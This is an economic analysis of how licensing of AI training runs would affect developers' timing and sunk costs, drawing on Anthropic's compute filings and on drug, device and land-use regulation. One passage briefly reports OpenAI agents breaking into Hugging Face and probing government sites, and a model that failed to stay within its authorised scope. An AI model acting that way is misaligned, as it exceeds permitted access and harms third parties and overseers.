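Suppose a developer needs a single licensing decision, which takes officials one year, and a data center that takes two years to build. Waiting for the decision before building would delay training by a year. If the developer starts building at once, it may have spent only 30 percent of its $1 billion by the time officials decide. If it could recover half of that, a refusal would cost it $150 million, or 15 percent of the total. That is below the previous section's cut-off of about 23 percent (for a 70 percent chance of approval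 and a delay that reduces profit by a tenth), so it should start building. If it had to spend the whole $1 billion before the decision and could recover only half, a refusal would cost it 50 percent of the total, so it should wait.

Approval risk would make a developer move sooner only if the licence covers the training run and leaves the developer free to build while waiting for approval. Moving sooner is also more likely if the developer can use the computing capacity for other things. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that longer lags and greater uncertainty no longer discourage investment if a project is reversible enough or growing fast enough.

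Jeon's own model concerns a rule that temporarily stops a firm from earning revenue. If the rule will end in one year and construction takes two, the rule does the firm no harm, because the firm would have had nothing to sell before it ended. If construction took no time, the firm would wait until the rule ended to invest. Jeon also finds that uncertainty about the completion date raises a project's value, provided the average date stays the same. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $1 billion that arrives in exactly three years is worth about $741 million today. If it is equally likely to arrive in one year or five, it is worth about $756 million, because arriving two years early adds more value than arriving two years late takes away. Uncertainty about how long a rule will last can sometimes help a firm too.

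A developer might build during the open-ended pause in the Sanders–Casar bill if the law allowed construction. But it could still fail to get a licence afterwards, whereas the rule in Jeon's model eventually lifts.

### When policy changes in jumps

The standard waiting model assumes that a project's value changes a little all the time, but taxes usually stay the same for years and then change a lot at once. Hassett and Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, compared the two patterns. When tax policy moved in random jumps, a greater chance of a change reduced the gain from waiting, and firms could invest sooner as uncertainty rose. In the earlier version, Hassett and Metcalf (1994) drew the stronger conclusion that tax uncertainty has the opposite effect to price uncertainty.

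Suppose a firm can claim a $100 million tax credit if it builds a factory today, and legislators may abolish the credit but won't increase it. The firm can't get a larger credit by waiting and may lose the one it has, so it has a reason to build now. An ordinary price, by contrast, could rise or fall, and a firm that waits can avoid investing just before a fall. If there were no credit yet but legislators were considering one, the firm would have a reason to wait.

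Stokey's firm, described in the previous section, also faces a sudden tax change but stops investing. It will pay the new rate on its future profits no matter when it invests, so investing early doesn't protect it. With a credit, however, the firm keeps the benefit once it has built the factory. The threat of a worse policy therefore brings investment forward only if the firm can avoid the new policy by investing before it takes effect.

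A company planning a training run just below the compute threshold might start early if a licensing law let officials lower the threshold at short notice. Recent changes in AI policy have been abrupt. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that technology companies had bet heavily on the Trump administration's hands-off approach and were shaken in June when it proposed a system for vetting models.

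Whether starting sooner would help depends on how a licensing law treated runs already under way. Suppose a developer could make $1 billion by starting a run today or $1.2 billion by waiting a year for better chips. If the law took effect during that year, a new run would have a 50 percent chance of approval. If the law exempted existing runs, the developer should start today when the chance of the law taking effect is above one in three. If existing runs needed approval too, at the same odds, and a refusal would leave the developer with a $500 million loss, it should wait however likely the law was.

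### Rushing to qualify for an exemption

The best evidence that firms hurry to escape a rule comes from land use. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied private forests in North Carolina, where the red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. Guidelines issued in 1985 required a landowner with a colony to protect 60 to 300 acres of forest. Protecting 200 acres could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 of timber. Until the birds arrived, the owner could legally keep them away by cutting the trees.

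An owner in their model should cut early if

probability that the restrictions will apply × loss if they do > cost of cutting early

Unlike in Bernanke's rule, the expected loss here is a reason to act rather than wait, because cutting the trees prevents the restriction.

Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 forest plots, made in 1984–85 and repeated in 1989–90. Owners harvested 385 of the plots between the surveys. Lueck and Michael measured each owner's risk of regulation by the number of woodpecker colonies nearby, since the birds can travel up to about 15 miles to find a new home. They accounted for differences in the age, value and species of the trees, the productivity of the land and the type of owner.

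A plot of 50-year-old trees with no bird colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of harvest during the period. The chance was 50.9 percent with 171 colonies within that distance, the average for the area where the birds were most common. Owners in that area also harvested about 3.3 years earlier than those in areas with few colonies. According to the paper, a few owners had probably made large changes. For example, if a tenth of owners cut their trees at 40 years old instead of 70, the average harvest age would fall by three years.

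The study is observational, and forests near many colonies could differ from others in unmeasured ways. The number of colonies within five miles had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because the law already stopped some of those owners from cutting. In a 2004 follow-up, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael found little evidence of early harvesting in the 1990s, possibly because the government had relaxed its approach by then. A 1992 draft manual roughly halved the acreage required for each colony, and a programme introduced in 1995 freed owners from further restrictions if they protected an agreed number of birds.

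Other cases suggest a rush can be much larger when owners know a rule is coming. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that North Carolina landowners drained wetlands at 15 to 20 times the usual annual rate within a few months in 1999, after regulators proposed stricter rules. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that development on habitat land sped up after events likely to make owners fear restrictions. By its preferred estimate, owners developed their land about a year early.

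A training licence would create a similar incentive if developers had advance notice and the law exempted runs that had started by a certain date. A developer can't respond as easily as a landowner, though, because it needs enough chips. At short notice it could bring forward only the runs that its existing capacity could handle, possibly with less preparation than it had planned. If the law also required permission to release a model, a developer that started early would avoid the training licence but might still be unable to sell the model.

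### Racing rivals

A developer may also hurry because a competitor could release a similar model first. In the one-application model, this raises the expected cost of waiting for a decision. Suppose waiting alone costs a tenth of the profit, and there is a one-in-three chance that a rival will release first and take 60 percent of the profit. The expected cost of waiting then rises to about 30 percent of the profit. At a 70 percent chance of approval, that raises the cut-off for the sunk share from about 23 to about 70 percent, so the developer is more likely to commit early.

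Competition could push developers to invest sooner if a licence delayed some of them more than others, for example by exempting smaller runs, reviewing applications one at a time or leaving foreign companies alone. If officials reviewed applications in the order they arrived, companies would also race to apply. But competition doesn't always speed up investment. Jeon describes a model by Weeds in which two firms may delay even though they are competing for a discovery that only one can profit from. A firm might hold back if it expected its rival to start in response.

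### Have AI developers brought runs forward?

There appears to be no public evidence that an AI developer has brought a training run forward to avoid a licensing rule. This is only weak evidence that none has, because companies rarely announce when a run starts and outsiders would find it hard to tell that one had started early. American developers have also had little reason to hurry, since a federal training licence has never been close to becoming law.

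On 19 November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department began requiring licences to limit Chinese developers' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. A week later, Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026) described delays and a search for other suppliers rather than a rush. Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model, and the rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot AI was trying to rent more capacity in Europe. Safeguards against training on American models' answers were also slowing both companies, so they may have been unable to finish before the rule took effect even if they had wanted to.

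## How much would a developer lose if a training run were refused?

The loss depends mostly on when officials refuse and what else the developer can do with its chips. A refusal before training leaves the chips free for other work, but one at the end of training comes after the developer has spent nearly all the money the run requires. Refusals also cost each developer more when they all get one at the same time, because they all have to find other uses for their chips.

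The sunk share includes only wasted spending, not the profit the developer would have made with approval. A refused developer misses out on that profit whether it committed its money before the decision or waited, so only the wasted spending is a reason to wait.

### Compute compared with ordinary plant

*Redeployment value* is what an asset is worth in its next best use when the planned one is forbidden. The standard examples in investment theory, such as an oil well or a factory built to make one product, have low redeployment value.

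In *Displaced Capital* (2001), Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro measured the resale value of equipment auctioned at aerospace plants in southern California that closed as defence spending fell. The owners received about 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, even after an allowance for the equipment's age. Other aerospace companies paid more than outside buyers did, and the most specialised equipment sold at the largest discounts.

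Amir Kermani and Yueran Ma found something similar across American industry in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (2023). They collected bankruptcy filings in which companies estimated what their assets would fetch in a liquidation. In the average industry, property, plant and equipment would fetch 35 percent of its value in the company's accounts. The rate varied a lot between industries and was higher for assets that were durable, easy to move and not customised for one owner.

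AI chips do well on two of those three counts. Most are standard products, and a developer can switch them to a different task without physically moving them. But they become outdated quickly, so a refusal that would cost little this year could cost much more if the developer had to find a new use for the same chips three years later.

Both studies also measure what owners get by selling, but a developer can often put its computing capacity to another use inside the company. In 2026, OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free capacity for coding and business products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Refusing a training run would also free capacity for other work.

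### What the money buys

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost, AI chips for 23 to 32 percent, other server parts for 15 to 22 percent, the links between servers for 9 to 13 percent, and energy for 2 to 6 percent. The staff share has probably fallen since, because spending on compute has grown so fast.

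The fast links between servers are the hardware most specific to training. In a large run, tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. A developer that switches a training cluster to inference therefore has a better network than it needs.

The loss also depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's graphics processors have many potential users, but Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, have fewer, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers them harder to lease again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. In October 2026 a group of banks and investors agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. Broadcom promised to make up any difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount if Anthropic failed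 to pay, up to about $43 billion. That is enough to cover an almost complete collapse in the resale price. The guarantee suggests that the lenders didn't want to rely on resale alone, though it isn't a forecast of such a collapse.

Developers often rent computing capacity rather than buying it. Many of the largest rental agreements are *take-or-pay contracts*, under which the customer pays for the capacity even if it goes unused. A developer whose training run is refused can still use the capacity for something else, but can't return it and may not have the right to rent it to another company.

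Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. A developer can't move a grid upgrade, and Anthropic promised in February 2026 to pay for all the upgrades needed to connect its data centers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). But a site that already has power is valuable to almost any AI company while others are waiting for connections. It would be much less valuable if a licensing law had made all AI companies scale back their plans.

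Staff can move to other projects, though the developer may pay some of them to do less useful work while it reorganises. Researchers who joined to build the largest models may leave. Data can be used to train a later or smaller model, but data collected for a particular purpose may be useless if officials objected to that purpose.

Before a large run, developers also do many smaller experiments to choose the model's design and training data. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that most of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. That money is spent whether or not officials approve the next run, although the results stay useful.

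The cost of applying, *c* in the model, includes any experiments that a developer must finish before it can submit a credible plan, and the developer can't avoid this expense by waiting. These experiments can make *c* far larger than the $20 million in the earlier example. If they cost $200 million, the developer wouldn't otherwise have done them, and waiting reduced the $1 billion profit by a tenth, applying would be worthwhile only if the chance of approval was above 22 percent.

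### Refusal before, during and after training

Suppose a run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days. At $4.08 per chip an hour, the April 2026 rental price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the computing capacity would cost about $880 million. If officials stop the run after a fraction *f* of it, the loss on that capacity is

*K* × [*f*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *f*)*m*]

where *K* is the $880 million, *v* is the share of the money already spent that the saved model preserves, and *m* is the share of the remaining capacity's cost that the developer loses by putting it to a different use.

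Suppose *v* is 40 percent and *m* is 10 percent (both figures are invented). A refusal before training then costs the developer about $88 million, a halt halfway through about $310 million, and a block after training about $530 million. If the saved model is worthless or the developer has to delete it, the halt costs about $480 million and the block costs the full $880 million.

Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, many times during a run, so a halt doesn't erase the training already done. If officials later lift the halt, training can continue from the last checkpoint, and the developer has lost mainly time. If they don't, the developer still has a partly trained model, which may be closer to the finished one than the fraction *f* suggests because training has diminishing returns.

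Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave a formula for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They estimated a language model's prediction error, or loss, as

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.82. With half the data it gives about 1.84, only 1 percent higher. That doesn't make the model worth 99 percent as much. Small differences in loss can separate a model that does a task reliably from one that doesn't, and customers may pay little for the second-best model. The formula also describes runs that ended as planned, with a final stage in which engineers make smaller and smaller adjustments. A suddenly halted run would lack that stage.

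A blocked model keeps more of its value if the developer can use it internally. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The developer could also build a safer version from the blocked model or use it to generate training data for a smaller one. A law that made certain capabilities illegal, as some accounts say the Sanders–Casar bill would, might rule out all these uses.

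OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are examples of halted and blocked training, though OpenAI acted by choice and not because a regulator refused a run. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it doesn't seem to have lost the model because of the pause.

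The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, reached a later stage. OpenAI shelved a public release planned for October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By then OpenAI had presumably paid for most of the training. It kept the model and could continue working on it, but lost the revenue from an autumn release.

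In a third, broader decision in late September, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). An official order of that kind would stop new models and remove much of the internal value of a finished one, although the chips could still run older models. OpenAI appears not to have published what any of these pauses cost. It could also end each pause when it was satisfied, whereas a refused applicant would have to satisfy the licensing authority.

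### One run and the fleet behind it

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing in November 2026 describe in unusual detail how a developer pays for compute. The company runs its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It has also written software that distributes work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A refused run would therefore leave a cluster idle only if Anthropic had set up that cluster for that run alone.

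In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which $2.38 billion, or 27 percent, went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of that went to large training runs, and a licensing requirement for those runs would not apply to most experiments or internal use.

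Anthropic said customers wanted more computing than it could supply. Its revenue in the same six months was $16.29 billion, or $6.84 for each dollar of compute used to serve customers. Capacity freed by a cancelled run and used to serve customers would have brought in about $1.37 for each dollar it cost, even if it earned only a fifth of that average. This test is rough, since additional customers may pay less than average and some revenue goes to resellers, but the margin above cost is wide.

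The third quarter gives better evidence of the value of one more chip. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That was about half of its $9.86 billion compute bill for the quarter. If officials had refused Anthropic a large run that summer, it could have used the spare chips in place of some of these purchases and saved more than the chips cost under contract. For computing capacity, the sunk share would have been about zero.

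Anthropic has promised to pay for a fleet with far more capacity than it uses today. The totals in its filings have changed several times, partly because it signed new deals and partly because the totals included different things.

| Document | Total | Period and detail |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft, which Reuters reported on 29 September | At least $518 billion | About a decade, six partners; about 80% non-cancellable or owed regardless of use |
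| First public filing, 26 October | Left blank | Listed individual contracts |
| Amendment of 2 November | $895.4 billion | Through 2045; $69.8 billion due within 12 months |
| Amendment of 10 November | $900.9 billion | Through 2045; $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027 |

The 80 percent comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* and matches the combined share of four suppliers in the draft: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31.4 billion). Most of the rest was an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI that Anthropic could largely cancel at 90 days' notice. The 80 percent shouldn't be applied to the later totals, which cover more deals and a much longer period. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that Anthropic largely can't back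 out of those commitments either. About half of the $900.9 billion ($451.6 billion) falls due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum in its Google or Amazon contract. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft came to $276.2 billion by 2 November. Anthropic can leave some contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach or fails to deliver the capacity, but none of the exit terms that Tom's Hardware lists would let it leave merely because officials refused it a training licence.

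The agreement with xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, is easier to end. It had grown to as much as $120.5 billion by October, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would then be committed to paying only about $9 billion at any time. Unfortunately for Anthropic, the chips it can return most easily are Nvidia's, which are also the easiest to rent to somebody else. It has much less freedom to give up the TPUs.

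The $880 million run is only about 1.2 percent of what Anthropic owes in the year to September 2027. Sean calculates that the company also had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. One refusal therefore wouldn't threaten its survival. A small developer with one rented cluster would be much more vulnerable, especially since the cloud company CoreWeave began asking smaller customers in late 2025 to sign for at least three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*.

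Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It would therefore already owe the money for the chips when it applied for a licence, and would owe the same amount whether it started the run, waited or never applied. The cost of using the chips for training would be what they could earn in other uses. Approval risk would matter more earlier, when the developer decides how many chips to order.

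When a developer is deciding how much computing capacity to order, its expected loss depends on how often officials refuse training runs. Suppose licensed training uses 30 percent of a fleet, officials refuse 30 percent of runs, and capacity loses 20 percent of its value when it moves to other work. The expected loss is then 1.8 percent of the fleet's cost (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2), or about $1.3 billion in a year when the developer owes $70.7 billion, which is a modest reason to order less. If officials refused every run and the capacity lost half its value, the loss would be 15 percent, or about $10.6 billion a year for as long as the refusals and payments continued.

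Even this assumes that customers would want to use the chips the developer could no longer train on. Anthropic must pay its suppliers for years, but many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A developer that couldn't train better models might lose those customers to one that could, just when it needed them to keep its chips in use.

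### When officials refuse every developer

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) explains why assets can sell for so little when a whole industry is in trouble. The buyers who can make the best use of a specialised asset are usually the seller's competitors. If the same downturn has hurt them, they can't afford it, and the asset goes to an outsider who has less use for it and pays less.

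If officials refused only one developer, its competitors would probably be glad to rent its chips, but if they refused every developer, those competitors would have spare capacity too. A general refusal could be worse than Shleifer and Vishny's case, in which competitors still know how to use the asset well and could do so if they had the money. After a general refusal, nobody could lawfully use the chips for what the developers bought them to do.

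How far rents would fall depends on how many more chips other users would take at a lower price. Suppose large training runs use 30 percent of all AI computing capacity, suppliers can't reduce that capacity quickly, and officials stop every run. Rents would have to fall until other users took the extra chips. With a constant price elasticity ε (the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent), the new rent as a fraction of the old one would be

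0.7^(1/ε)

Rents fall by about 16 percent if ε is 2, 30 percent if it is 1, and 51 percent if it is 0.5. A developer whose contract fixed the old price would still pay it in full, although the capacity would be worth only the new, lower price.

Unmet demand would soften the fall in rents. If customers were already waiting at current prices, as Anthropic's were in 2026, they could take some of the capacity before rents fell. A general refusal might also make developers compete less on new models and more on serving existing ones, which could increase demand for inference. But if buyers had been ordering computing because they expected models to keep improving, a long stop to training could reduce that demand.

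### Rental prices and ageing chips

A developer could lose almost any share of its chip rent, because rents have moved so far in both directions. In 2023, renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips could cost about $8 an hour. By October 2024, several marketplaces offered them for less than $2, according to Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s* (2024). A developer that had signed a long contract at the 2023 price and was then refused permission to train could have recovered about a quarter of its rent by subletting the chips.

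The rent for an hour on a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 in February 2026 to $4.08 in April, according to the Ornn Compute Price Index, cited by The Decoder. A developer that had fixed the February price and could re-let its unused chips at the April price would have made a 48 percent profit on them. These prices are for immediate rental, and they vary more than prices in long contracts. The figures are also several months old, though Anthropic's expensive purchases in the third quarter suggest that chips were still scarce in September.

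Hindustan Times reported that prices had risen across Nvidia's whole range, so older chips were becoming more expensive too. A chip's market value can therefore rise as it ages, but only when demand grows faster than the supply of new and better chips. A licensing law that stopped large runs would remove part of that demand.

Companies disagree somewhat about how long the equipment stays useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing faster technological change, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. These are accounting estimates of how long a server will earn anything, and most of the earnings may come early. If a chip lasts five years and its rent falls by 30 percent each year, it earns 36 percent of its lifetime rent in the first year. The common straight-line accounting method would put that year's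 share at 20 percent.

With chip rents falling, a developer that left new chips idle for a year while waiting for a licence decision would lose more than a third of what they would ever earn. It would rarely do that, because it could use the chips for inference in the meantime and lose only the difference in value between the two uses. The risk of a large loss is greater for a cluster that officials want to inspect before it goes into service, or for one that the developer can't easily interrupt once customers depend on it.

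Ageing also affects the run itself, because chips that were the best available when the developer applied may no longer be the best when it gets permission, and a competitor with newer ones could train a similar model more cheaply. A developer that hadn't yet bought its chips could avoid this by buying newer ones after approval. But developers order chips 12 to 18 months ahead, so few could wait for approval before ordering.

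### Estimates of the sunk share

The following estimates are for a run that is refused before training starts, when the developer has committed $700 million to computing capacity, $200 million to staff and $100 million to data and other preparation, for a total of $1 billion. This split and the loss rates are assumptions.

| Spending | Share lost in the low case | Share lost in the high case |
|---|---|---|
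| Computing capacity, $700 million | 5% | 60% |
| Staff, $200 million | 20% | 50% |
| Data and other preparation, $100 million | 25% | 80% |
| Whole project | 10% | 60% |

In the low case, officials refuse one developer while chips are scarce, and the developer moves its capacity to customers within weeks. The 5 percent loss covers the disruption and the unused part of the network. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that the loss could be zero in such conditions. In the high case, officials refuse everyone, and demand for other uses doesn't grow enough to fill the gap. The 60 percent loss on capacity lies between the 51 percent fall in the elasticity example and the roughly 75 percent fall in H100 rents between 2023 and 2024. It is also fairly close to the losses on ordinary equipment found by Ramey and Shapiro and by Kermani and Ma.

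Putting these shares into the cut-off formula gives the lowest chance of approval at which the developer should commit its money before the decision. The first two rows are for a developer that could wait for the decision instead, and they use the project worth $2 billion. The last two rows are for a developer that must commit before the decision or give up the project, and they include a $20 million application cost.

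| Developer's position | Sunk share 10% | Sunk share 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Can wait; delay costs 10% of profit | 50% | 86% |
| Can wait; delay costs 30% of profit | 25% | 67% |
| Must commit first; project worth $2 billion | 11% | 39% |
| Must commit first; project worth $1.2 billion | 40% | 78% |

With a sunk share of 10 percent, a developer that would lose a tenth of its profit by waiting should commit early even if its chance of approval is only slightly better than even. With a sunk share of 60 percent, it should wait unless approval is fairly certain. The less profitable project is sensitive to the chance of approval in both cases. Even with a low sunk share, a developer that had to commit before the licensing decision should drop the project if the chance of approval was below 40 percent.

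The estimate should use the share a developer would lose under the conditions in which officials would refuse, which may differ from what it would lose today. If officials would mostly refuse because of problems with a particular company's plan, the chips would keep their value elsewhere and the loss would be closer to the low case. If they would mostly refuse after a serious accident or a change of government, they would probably refuse several developers at once, and the chips would lose more of their value. A developer that expects this second kind of refusal should use a share near the high case, even if it could currently find a customer for every chip it owns.

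## What do drugs, medical devices and modified crops show about abandoned applications?

A company that develops a drug, a medical device or a genetically modified crop pays for years of research before a regulator decides whether it may sell the product. Economists have studied these industries for decades and find that companies start or finish fewer projects when approval gets slower or more expensive, that small companies respond most, and that bad news about one product leads other companies to drop theirs. It is much harder to tell how many of the lost projects were worth having, because nobody finishes testing a product that its developer has abandoned.

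Most drug projects end before a regulator could refuse them. Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting collected records of 16,723 drugs that had reached clinical development in the United States, of which companies had submitted only 2,789 (16.7 percent) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many of the others presumably failed for scientific or commercial reasons, but some companies may have stopped because they expected the FDA to refuse approval.

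### How a regulator learns from an application

Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), model this decision as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm has one product and knows whether it is strong or weak, while the regulator knows only how common each kind is. The firm can test the product, submit it for approval or abandon it, and both see the test results. After two tests the firm must submit or abandon the product. The regulator then approves or refuses any product submitted. The firm profits from any approved product, but the regulator wants to approve only products above its own standard.

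Each product has an estimated quality, which both sides update as results come in:

estimated quality = (*a* + *s*) / (*n* + *t*)

Here *t* is the number of tests so far, *s* is the number passed, and *a* and *n* represent what the firm knew at the start. In this example, which uses invented numbers, *n* is 10, and *a* is 2 for a strong product and 1 for a weak one. Quality, the chance that the product works, starts at 20 percent for a strong product and 10 percent for a weak one. Passing the first test raises these to 27 and 18 percent. The regulator's standard is 24 percent, and 30 percent of products are strong. A test costs $1 million, submitting costs $100 million, and a working product is worth $1 billion.

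Of every 100 products that pass their first test, 46 are strong and 54 are weak. Their average quality is 22.4 percent, so if firms submitted them all, the regulator would refuse them all. But a firm with a weak product could test it again instead. If the regulator refuses 31 percent of early applications, the firm expects to make about $26 million either way. In equilibrium, every firm with a strong product and about half of those with weak ones submit early, which raises the average quality of applications to exactly 24 percent. An early application is therefore evidence of quality, because firms with strong products are more likely to make one.

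The regulator still can't tell strong products from weak ones, so it refuses about the same share of each, 14 of the 46 strong products and 8 of the 26 weak ones that firms submit. Firms test the other 28 weak products again and abandon the 23 that fail.

| How the regulator decides | Strong products approved, of 46 | Weak products approved, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of 22%, so one pass is enough | 46 | 54 |
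| Standard of 24%, with discretion | 32 | 23 |
| Published rule that requires two passes | 13 | 10 |

Raising the standard from 22 to 24 percent removes 31 weak products and 14 strong ones. The refusals would look unpredictable to the firms because two products with the same test record can get different decisions.

The last row shows a by-right system, which loses more strong products than discretion does because a strong product has only a 27 percent chance of passing the second test. The regulator might still prefer this rule, since every weak product it approved would have reached its standard by the time of approval. Under discretion, 18 of the 23 weak products approved would not have reached it. A second equilibrium is also possible with the same numbers, in which the regulator refuses every application made after a single test and good products arrive later.

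In this model the regulator refuses good products, but firms never abandon them. Carpenter and Ting say that firms might abandon them if the model allowed more testing or a lower standard. An added cost before submission could also lead firms to give up. When approval after one pass is certain, a firm with a strong product expects to make $173 million by submitting it. With a 31 percent chance of refusal, it expects only $89 million. If the firm first had to spend another $120 million preparing the application, it would continue if approval were certain but give up if it faced that chance of refusal.

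### Large and small firms in the model

Carpenter and Ting assume that tests cost large, experienced companies less than small ones. A small firm with a weak product is therefore more tempted to submit early to avoid paying for another test. The regulator responds by refusing early applications from small firms more often, including those for good products. After long testing, it refuses small firms less often than large ones, because a small firm is unlikely to pay for more tests unless it is confident in its product.

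In the example, the rate of early refusals stays between 30 and 31 percent when the cost of a test falls from $1.3 million to $100,000. But if a product fails its first test and passes its second, the regulator refuses it 39 percent of the time when a test costs $100,000, compared with 31 percent when it costs $1.3 million.

Carpenter and Ting checked the predictions against two samples of approved drugs, of 196 and 1,071 drugs. They counted an approval as a probable mistake if the drug later needed serious new warnings, if another developed country withdrew it, or if it never reached several such countries. For drugs with long development times, the more experienced large companies had fewer mistaken approvals, as the model predicts. The results for short development times were mixed. The study covers only bad drugs that the FDA approved, because it would be almost impossible to identify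 good drugs that every country had wrongly refused, so it gives little direct evidence about good projects lost.

### The 1962 drug amendments

The oldest evidence on lost projects comes from a change in American drug law. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but let them sell it unless the FDA objected, normally within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that a drug worked and made companies wait for the FDA's approval.

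Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), used data from before 1962 to forecast how many new drugs companies would have introduced without that year's drug amendments. The number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed nearly all of the fall to the amendments. He found little sign that the amendments had mainly kept ineffective drugs off the market, and estimated that the net harm to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

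One reply is that drug research was becoming less productive anyway. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, compares the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules much less. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, regulation reduced it by about half, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

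Critics also doubted that the old drugs had worked as well as Peltzman thought. The FDA reviewed products from before 1962 and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of 3,443, or about 30 percent, ineffective. Some of the drugs that never reached the market would probably have been ineffective too.

Another reply is that approval can make buyers more willing to try a new product. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff model this effect in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009). If the effect is strong enough, some firms may enter a market only because a regulator vouches for its products. A hospital or bank might likewise be more willing to buy an AI model that a regulator had examined. A licence to train would raise buyers' confidence less than a licence to release, because officials would grant the training licence before the model existed.

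Small companies seem to have suffered most from the amendments. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Thomas found that research productivity fell sharply at smaller American drug companies. Larger companies also lost some productivity, but weaker competition more than made up for it.

### Medical devices and the cost of going first

The FDA has also regulated medical devices since 1976, and the riskiest need its approval before sale. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device with the companies that followed. It covered 847 approvals of 249 types of device between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). First entrants waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for approval, which implies roughly 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimated that this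 delay costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

Approval times fell after the FDA published guidelines on what an application should contain, so much of the delay seems to have arisen because neither the company nor the FDA knew what evidence was enough. Later applicants could learn this from the first company's application. The novelty of the technology had little to do with the delay.

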